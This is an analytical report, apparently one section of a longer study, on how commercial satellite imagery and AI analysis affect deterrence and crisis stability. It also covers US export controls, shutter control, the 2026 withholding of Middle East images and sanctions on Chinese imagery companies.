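The main argument that satellites improve stability is that they make surprise attacks harder. Large attacks require preparations that the intended victim can see, and attackers know this, so many should give up or negotiate. The argument depends on satellites, unlike most spying, still working when the target knows about them. A state that knows a satellite is overhead still cannot easily hide an army.

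Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that those in which one or both had reconnaissance satellites were less likely to enter military disputes with high casualties. The effect was statistically significant and strongest when both states had satellites. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they say the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

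The states that first launched such satellites differed from others in many ways, and the earliest also had nuclear weapons, so statistical controls can only partly account for these differences. Serious disputes also became rarer when the possible aggressor had satellites, which the loss of surprise does not explain. Early and Gartzke argue that both sides know satellites help an attacker, so the weaker side makes concessions before fighting starts. If so, there were fewer wars partly because stronger states got what they wanted by threat.

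The data are also of limited use for understanding today's market. Good commercial images were available only in the last decade of the period, though Early and Gartzke report that a limited test of the images' effect pointed in the same direction. The data end before modern AI could have had any influence.

Early and Gartzke applied their theory to Ukraine just before Russia's invasion, writing in Good Authority that Moscow could no longer achieve strategic surprise and that the scale of the invasion it would need "could give Putin pause". Satellite images did expose the build-up, and American and British officials publicly predicted the attack, but Putin invaded anyway. In a later 360info article, Early and Gartzke compared satellites to security cameras, which deter many criminals but not all.

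A single failure does not refute a claim about averages, but it does show where the reasoning fails. Suppose an attacker values victory at 100 and the expected losses from war at 60. If losing surprise cuts the chance of victory from 70% to 50%, the attack is no longer worthwhile, but it still is if the chance falls from 95% to 85%. Putin seems to have expected an easy victory, so exposure removed an advantage that he did not think he needed. The threat of invasion also let him publicly demand concessions from NATO while many observers thought he was bluffing.

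The same thing happened in 2026, when MizarVision publicised the American build-up before the attack on Iran. The two cases show that exposure alone rarely stops a strong state that is confident of winning. Space Diplomacy's *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming* (2026), a newsletter by a co-author of research on small satellites, goes further and concludes from such cases that images do not deter great powers. That conclusion is too strong, because the cases include only wars that happened, and nobody can list the attacks that leaders quietly abandoned.

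Warning helped Ukraine more after the war began than before it. According to Early and Gartzke, the predictions forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans, images sped up international sanctions, and American intelligence helped Ukrainian troops find armoured columns. For a state without satellites, the larger benefit of warning may be having time to prepare and allies who believe it.

### Estimates and official claims

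Uncertainty about an opponent's forces encourages planners to assume the worst and build more weapons. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite images had helped show that it had only a small number, which weakened the case for building more American missiles to catch up.

Images of missile silos reduce such fears only if they show which silos hold missiles. A cautious American planner has to allow for a missile in each of the roughly 320 new silos discovered in China in 2021. If China put missiles in only 32 of them, an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would still need 640 warheads, and on average one missile would survive. Uncertainty about which silos are loaded can therefore feed an arms race and also make China's missiles safer, even though everyone can see the silos.

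Independent checks can calm a crisis when a government exaggerates. After North Korea claimed in 2022 that it had successfully launched its largest missile, Payload's *Satellite Imagery Raises Doubts on North Korean Claims of Successful "Monster Missile" Launch* reported that analysts doubted the claim after comparing Planet images of a site near Pyongyang from before and after mid-March. Checks can also confirm bad news. In 2018 Jeffrey Lewis's team used old commercial images to show that a North Korean missile factory was still active, according to the Pulitzer Center. That finding made diplomacy harder for anyone who wanted to believe that production had stopped, but a dispute based on accurate facts is less likely to end in miscalculation.

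More images also mean more chances to misread them. In 2017 satellites photographed people apparently playing volleyball at North Korea's nuclear test site, and some analysts wondered whether a test would be delayed. Lewis told Quartz that the site was active and something was always going on there. Even an accurate image may persuade few people who have reasons to reject it. *Debunking warfare narratives* (Akcinaroglu, Karakoc and Tonguc, 2024) reports a survey of Russians about using commercial satellite images to counter disinformation, and identifies confirmation bias as a main obstacle.

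### Attacks on the satellites

Both sets of arguments assume that the satellites keep working. Older warning systems were fairly safe because they had little use in conventional war and an attack on them would have looked like the start of a nuclear one, according to CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?*. Modern imaging satellites also guide conventional forces, so an opponent has a strong reason to blind them early. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* predicts that attacks on space systems will become a normal part of battle. If the same satellites also watch for nuclear launches, the victim may not know whether the attacker meant to weaken its conventional forces or its nuclear warning.

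Large satellite constellations are harder to destroy but not necessarily harder to blind. In an article summarised by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University, Stephen Biddle, Ivan Oelrich and Paul van Hooft argue that ground-based jammers and lasers can defeat them if land forces adapt. Burdette (2025) examines how well US constellations could withstand Chinese attacks and still support a defence of Taiwan. Conventional wisdom gives the attacker overwhelming advantages in such a contest.

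If Biddle and his co-authors are right, jamming would make mobile missiles safer and ease the fear of a first strike. It would also let an army hide its final moves before an invasion. A sudden loss of images would be a warning, though a much less precise one.

### What comes from AI and what from cheaper images

Governments, researchers and armed groups gain different things from imagery, and the gains vary with the force they are watching.

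| Force | Effect of cheaper images alone | What AI adds | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear silos | Public counts; little new for major powers | Faster search for new sites | Researchers and states without satellites |
| Mobile nuclear launchers | Occasional sightings | Wide searches before the trail goes cold | Major powers with many sensors and missiles |
| Missile submarines at sea | Almost nothing | Help in reading undersea sensor data | A few navies |
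| Fixed conventional bases | Targets and damage checks | Some saved labour | Weaker states with missiles |
| Armies massing for invasion | Days or weeks of warning | A watch on many sites at once | Defenders without satellites |

Most of the effects with good evidence come from cheaper images rather than AI analysis. People found the Chinese missile silos by examining satellite images, and the military build-up around Ukraine was so large that it would have been obvious without a trained detector. Early and Gartzke's data predate these AI tools. The survey experiments tested how people respond to images, regardless of whether a person or a model had analysed them.

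AI matters most to the arguments with the least public evidence, especially those about finding mobile launchers. A person cannot check thousands of kilometres of road in the few minutes before a launcher moves on, so threatening a large mobile force would require automated detection. It would also require frequent sensor coverage, reliable identification and enough weapons to strike at once. Only the largest military powers could afford all of that, and for the foreseeable future their most likely targets are states with a few launchers and a small road network. Those states have the strongest reason to disperse their launchers early in a crisis, and they are also the least able to find out whether anyone is tracking them.

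## Export controls, sanctions and limits on imagery

Governments have tried to restrict satellite images and AI because they fear what an opponent could do with them. The United States has gone furthest, with rules on analysis software, AI models, chips, satellites and images, and with sanctions on foreign sellers. Each restriction works only while the buyers it targets cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

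### The 2020 rule on analysis software

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence to send one kind of image-analysis software to any country except Canada. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the stated reason is that such software may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The rule, known by its list number, 0D521, covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points that describe a surface). The software also had to meet four conditions:

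1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
2. It makes the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the examples.
4. It finds objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

A program that lacked any one of these features needed no licence under the rule. Berkeley Lab's staff notice *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* states that the rule also did not cover the technology needed to develop the controlled software, or products that used that software.

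The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the software in a temporary category that lasts one year. It could extend the control twice if the United States proposed the same control to other exporting countries. Within the first year, the United States submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, which moved its end date to 6 January 2023.

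The control has almost certainly lapsed. Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software, with 6 January 2023 as the date it becomes EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export regulations but on no control list and seldom need a licence. A copy checked in June 2026 shows no amendment to the table after January 2022. BIS would have had to publish any third extension, and moving the software to a permanent category would normally have removed it from the table. Its continued listing is little evidence that the control is still in force, since the table also lists an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016. The change to EAR99 needs no announcement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, explained when the control began that the software would become EAR99 if Wassenaar did not adopt the control.

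Russia could have blocked the proposal, because it is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. Even if adopted, the proposal would have helped less than it seems because China is not a member.

### The four conditions and a model prompted in text

The rule describes how analysts built detectors in the late 2010s. The table applies the rule's conditions to a pre-trained model that detects objects the user describes in text, such as OWL-ViT in Vantor's monitoring product, and to a platform such as Picterra, which The New York Times used to find bomb craters.

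| Condition | Model prompted in text | Platform that learns from marked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interface for collecting examples | No, the user types a description | Yes |
| Adjusts scale, colour and rotation of examples | No, the user supplies none | Depends on the software |
| Trains a convolutional network on them | No, the developer has already trained the model | Yes, if the network is convolutional |
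| Matches rotational patterns | No, it compares embeddings | Depends on the software |

The prompted model meets none of the four conditions, and the rule applies only to software that meets all four. The model would probably also fall outside the opening definition, because its developers designed it for images in general and many such models are vision transformers, not convolutional networks. Even the platform could avoid the rule by skipping the rotation step. A coding agent that writes its own training program would also fall outside the rule, because it has no interface for marking objects.

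BIS could have written a broader rule covering any software that finds objects in overhead images, but it would have included general vision-language models, which people also use to read receipts and sort photographs. No government could keep those models from foreign users. A narrow definition avoids this problem but goes out of date when developers change their methods.

### Model weights and chips

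US controls on AI models themselves never took full effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except for open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

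The rule would have missed satellite imagery models anyway. Nvidia's A800 chip performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 57,600 chip-hours that Chang Guang used for CGEarthEye, its foundation model, come to no more than

57,600 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 6.5 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/1,500 of the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover many harmless ones.

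Chip controls came closer to affecting Chang Guang. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so the company designed the A800 to sell to commercial customers in China, with the same processing speed but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test. The A800 has needed a licence since then because its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

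The slower data rate matters most when thousands of chips train one model, so it probably made little difference to Chang Guang, which used 16. The 2023 rule did not stop the training either. CGEarthEye's training images include some from the end of 2023, so the company must have finished the model after the rule took effect. It may have bought the chips earlier, while sales were legal, and export rules give Washington little control over chips already in China.

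Blocking the A800 from the start would have slowed the company rather than stopped it. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, falls below the 2023 thresholds, and about 40 of them match the raw speed of 16 A800s. Washington has since loosened the controls in one respect. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which scores more than three times as high as the A800.

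### Licence terms against military use

Some developers forbid military use of their models by contract, as Meta does in its licence for DINOv3, the strongest public backbone for high-resolution images. To enforce the ban, Meta would have to learn of a violation and sue in a court that would act, and neither is likely when a foreign army has downloaded the weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's language model, although its terms barred military use. Days later Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

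A user who wants to respect the terms can often choose another model. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, has an open-source licence that allows use for any purpose, and its frozen backbone detected objects nearly as well as CGEarthEye. NASA and IBM's Prithvi models have the same kind of licence.

The clauses therefore mostly restrain users who worry about lawsuits, such as defence contractors in countries friendly to the United States. A developer has more control over a model that runs only on its own servers, because it can see the requests and close accounts. But it has to be willing to use that control, and its policies can change. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Vantor now offers governments Google's Earth AI models inside classified systems.

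### US satellite licences and shutter control

Since 1992 US companies have needed a government licence to operate imaging satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences, which can allow the government to stop or limit commercial imaging of an area, a power called shutter control.

The U.S. Department of Commerce rewrote its rules for licensing private remote sensing satellites in 2020. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) is meant to keep the United States the "flag of choice" for private operators, who might otherwise set up abroad. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) sorts satellite systems into three tiers according to who else already sells substantially the same images.

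| Tier | Who already sells similar images | Does shutter control apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers without a US licence, such as foreign companies | No |
| 2 | Only US-licensed companies | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and the government can add temporary conditions |

When the secretary of defense or the secretary of state decides that a limit is necessary, the Commerce Department issues a "limited-operations directive". The operator then has to stop collecting or distributing the images in question and give officials immediate access to check that it has done so. Tier 1 systems are exempt because foreign sellers could supply the same images, as National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* explains.

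The reach of shutter control therefore shrinks as foreign satellites improve. The Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization* commits the office to updating the thresholds at least quarterly. A system can move down a tier, but it keeps the lower tier only while its own capabilities do not change. Airbus and Chang Guang both sell 30 cm images, so resolution alone would no longer put a US optical satellite above Tier 1. But revisit rate also counts, and few foreign companies can match Planet's near-daily images of most of the Earth's land.

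In every tier, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment bars US companies from distributing images of Israel that are sharper than those commercially available from elsewhere. Michigan Public (2023) notes that the limit has also covered Palestinian territories such as Gaza. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that the limit stayed at 2 m for over two decades, although by 2012 Airbus and a South Korean satellite were already supplying sharper images. In 2020 NOAA lowered the limit to 0.4 m, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries offered better than 2 m. For at least eight years before that, US companies could not sell images as sharp as those their foreign competitors supplied. A lorry 12 m long and 3 m wide covers 9 pixels at 2 m and 225 at 0.4 m, enough for analysts to recognise it as a vehicle rather than a smudge.

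Export rules for satellites and their parts are separate from the rules on images. In October 2024 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements for sending certain remote-sensing spacecraft to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and eased the rules on some less sensitive parts for a wider group of allies. The changes help allies build their own fleets but did not open sales to China or Iran.

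### Rules in China, Germany and France

Chinese law on imagery mainly protects China's own secrets. Rules issued in 2011 limit publicly used satellite and aerial images to a resolution of 0.5 m and forbid labels on secret sites. They did not prevent MizarVision from publicly marking aircraft at US bases. The Chinese state can intervene, because civil space launches have needed a permit since 2002. But TEE-01B, the satellite that Iran's Revolutionary Guards acquired, was launched in June 2024, three months before the Guards signed their contract. A check at launch would have caught the sale only if the company had already declared its buyer.

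Germany regulates individual orders under its Satellite Data Security Act of 2007. A company selling images from a high-grade satellite must consider how much detail the image shows, which area it covers, who wants it and how soon they would get it. If the combination is sensitive, the company needs the government's permission. A fresh image of a foreign base for an unknown buyer could fail the check, while a month-old image for a newspaper could pass. Unlike a ban on a whole region, this method distinguishes between customers, but it depends on sellers knowing who they are. French law requires companies that distribute high-resolution images to declare their activity and allows the government to restrict it, which gives the government some control over Airbus's distribution of images.

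### The 2026 withholding of Middle East images

On 6 March, a week into the war with Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within days it extended the delay to two weeks and applied it to Iran and allied bases as well. On 4 April it stopped general release of these images altogether, starting with those taken on 9 March. Customers could still request individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

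The companies gave different accounts of the US government's role in the restrictions. Planet told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" in the region, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls on who could order or buy images of places where US and allied forces were operating. SatNews (2026) describes the restrictions as shutter control, but *Blind Spots* reports that the US government has never formally invoked that power.

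For the US government, a request had advantages over an order. The 2020 rules promised to limit formal restrictions to the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and exempted Tier 1 systems. Neither limit applies to a request, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Companies also have reason to agree because the US government is their largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025.

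Washington had used commercial pressure before, in October 2001, when the US mapping agency paid at least $1.9 million for exclusive rights to Ikonos images of Afghanistan. This worked because Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite with a resolution of 1 m. Planet alone now has more than 200 satellites, and Kruczek considers buying up the market financially absurd. Companies have also held back images of other wars. In November 2023 Semafor reported that Planet and Maxar, now Vantor, were delaying pictures of Gaza, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit images of its territory.

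Planet began restoring access to its Middle East images in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). The reseller Apollo Mapping had been unable to deliver sharp images of certain zones, including some places in Europe and North America. In October it told customers that these zones had "shrunk significantly" (Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). By November Planet had still only partly restored access to its images.

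### Who lost access

Ollie Ballinger, an open-source analyst, and the journalist Zach Toombs argued against the restrictions in a November opinion article in The New York Times, summarised by Militarnyi. They noted that the withheld areas included Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as places with US troops. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, told them that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places once US companies stopped. The restrictions may therefore deprive journalists and aid groups of images that adversaries can still get.

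O'Connell's claim is plausible, though there are no published sales figures to test it against. Iran still had sharp images, because it released them. Journalists still bought images from European, South American and Asian suppliers, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for one image. The Washington Post counted the damage at US bases without new images from Planet.

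Investigators could not easily make up for the lost speed. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. Images of the bombed school in Minab came out before the delays began. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more heavily until it could confirm them, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security organization, thought the policy affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield (Gohd, *'It probably will start a precedent'*, 2026).

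### The security case in reply

The security case for limiting imagery is that an attacker can use fresh images to find troops in temporary camps and along supply lines, and to check whether a strike hit before deciding to fire again. SatNews cites reports from the front that forces in the region used commercial images early in the war to watch such camps and guide missile attacks. Columbia Journalism Review, however, found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company. Both accounts could be true if the images came from non-US sellers or passed through intermediaries such as MizarVision, whose Western suppliers are in dispute.

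More images would have helped Iran, since its own satellite gave it at most about one daylight look at a base each day. Suppose an aircraft stays for 12 hours and each look has a 50% chance of spotting it. By the formula used earlier for halted units, one look a day gives a 22% chance of catching the aircraft. Another five Planet images a day from an intermediary would raise that to 78%. This is a good argument for delaying the release of images, since the aircraft would have left before they appeared.

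The need to keep targeting images from adversaries is a much weaker argument for an indefinite hold. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who accepts that need, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay is enough to meet it. He suspected that embarrassing revelations were behind the longer hold. A two-week-old image can still show an adversary whether a fuel tank burned or a radar is back in place, but Iran could photograph fixed targets itself, and it published sharp pictures of the damage within three days of its July strike in Jordan. The longer hold therefore denied Iran little and greatly hindered independent investigators.

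The safety of US troops also doesn't easily justify including Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet had said it wanted to protect allied personnel too, and Israeli forces were fighting in both places, but that reason would cover almost any war involving a US ally. Congress may now want something firmer than voluntary requests. According to Militarnyi, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

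### Sanctions on Chinese companies

The US government has no licensing power over Chinese satellite companies, so it has used sanctions. These freeze a company's property in the United States, bar Americans from doing business with it, and may make foreign banks reluctant to handle its money.

The United States first sanctioned Chang Guang on 12 December 2023, under an executive order directed at Russia. On 8 May 2026 it sanctioned the company again, along with MizarVision and The Earth Eye, under an order on Iran's conventional arms. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the State Department accuses Chang Guang of collecting images of US and allied facilities to meet Iranian requests, The Earth Eye of supplying images to Iran, and MizarVision of publishing images detailing US military activity.

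There is little sign that the sanctions worked. Chang Guang kept launching satellites after it was sanctioned in 2023, and the 2026 accusations against it concern conduct more than two years later. If US officials are right that Iran obtained Chinese images before and after the strike in Jordan on 17 July, the supply continued for more than two months after the May sanctions. The sanctions may have raised the companies' costs or deterred other sellers, but either effect would be hard to see from outside.

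Sanctions probably affect each company differently. Chang Guang owns its satellites and can sell to customers in China. MizarVision owns no satellites and buys images, so it has more to lose if Western suppliers and their resellers refuse to deal with it, though its Chinese suppliers do not have the same reason to refuse. The Earth Eye had already handed over TEE-01B, and sanctioning the builder cannot reverse that transfer.

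The Guards still need ground stations to direct the satellite and receive its images. Emposat, which provided them, was not among the four entities the State Department named in May. Some of Emposat's stations are outside China, and the host governments could ask whose satellites they serve. Closing a few stations would only slow the delivery of images, because the satellite could send them when it passed over another.

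Punishing a company for publishing satellite images also raises the question of how its work differs from that of open-source investigators. MizarVision labelled images of US bases and posted them publicly, and researchers in the United States did much the same with Chinese missile silos. The State Department has not published a standard that separates the two cases, such as one based on the age of the images or whether the publisher knew that an attack was likely.

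### The control that still binds

Recent, sharp satellite images are the only thing a user needs that still comes from a small number of sellers that governments can supervise. Anyone can download a capable model and run it on a single consumer graphics card. But an image taken yesterday with half-metre pixels has to come from a satellite operator, and nearly all operators answer to a government that licenses them or could stop their launches.

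How effective this control is depends on the buyer. Iran's supply of images depended on the Chinese and probably the Russian government, so the United States could reduce it only by persuading or pressuring them. An armed group without such a patron is easier to stop, provided sellers know who their customers are. It could order through a front company, and marketplaces that connect buyers with dozens of suppliers make this easier unless they check who the buyer is and what area the order covers. A newspaper that orders under its own name is the easiest customer to refuse.

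A short delay in releasing high-resolution images of active battlefields, with exceptions for vetted customers, would cover the period when images are most useful for attacking moving forces. US and European companies could agree to this without China. The delay would hinder armed groups and poor states with no other supplier, but it would have little effect on a state with its own satellite.
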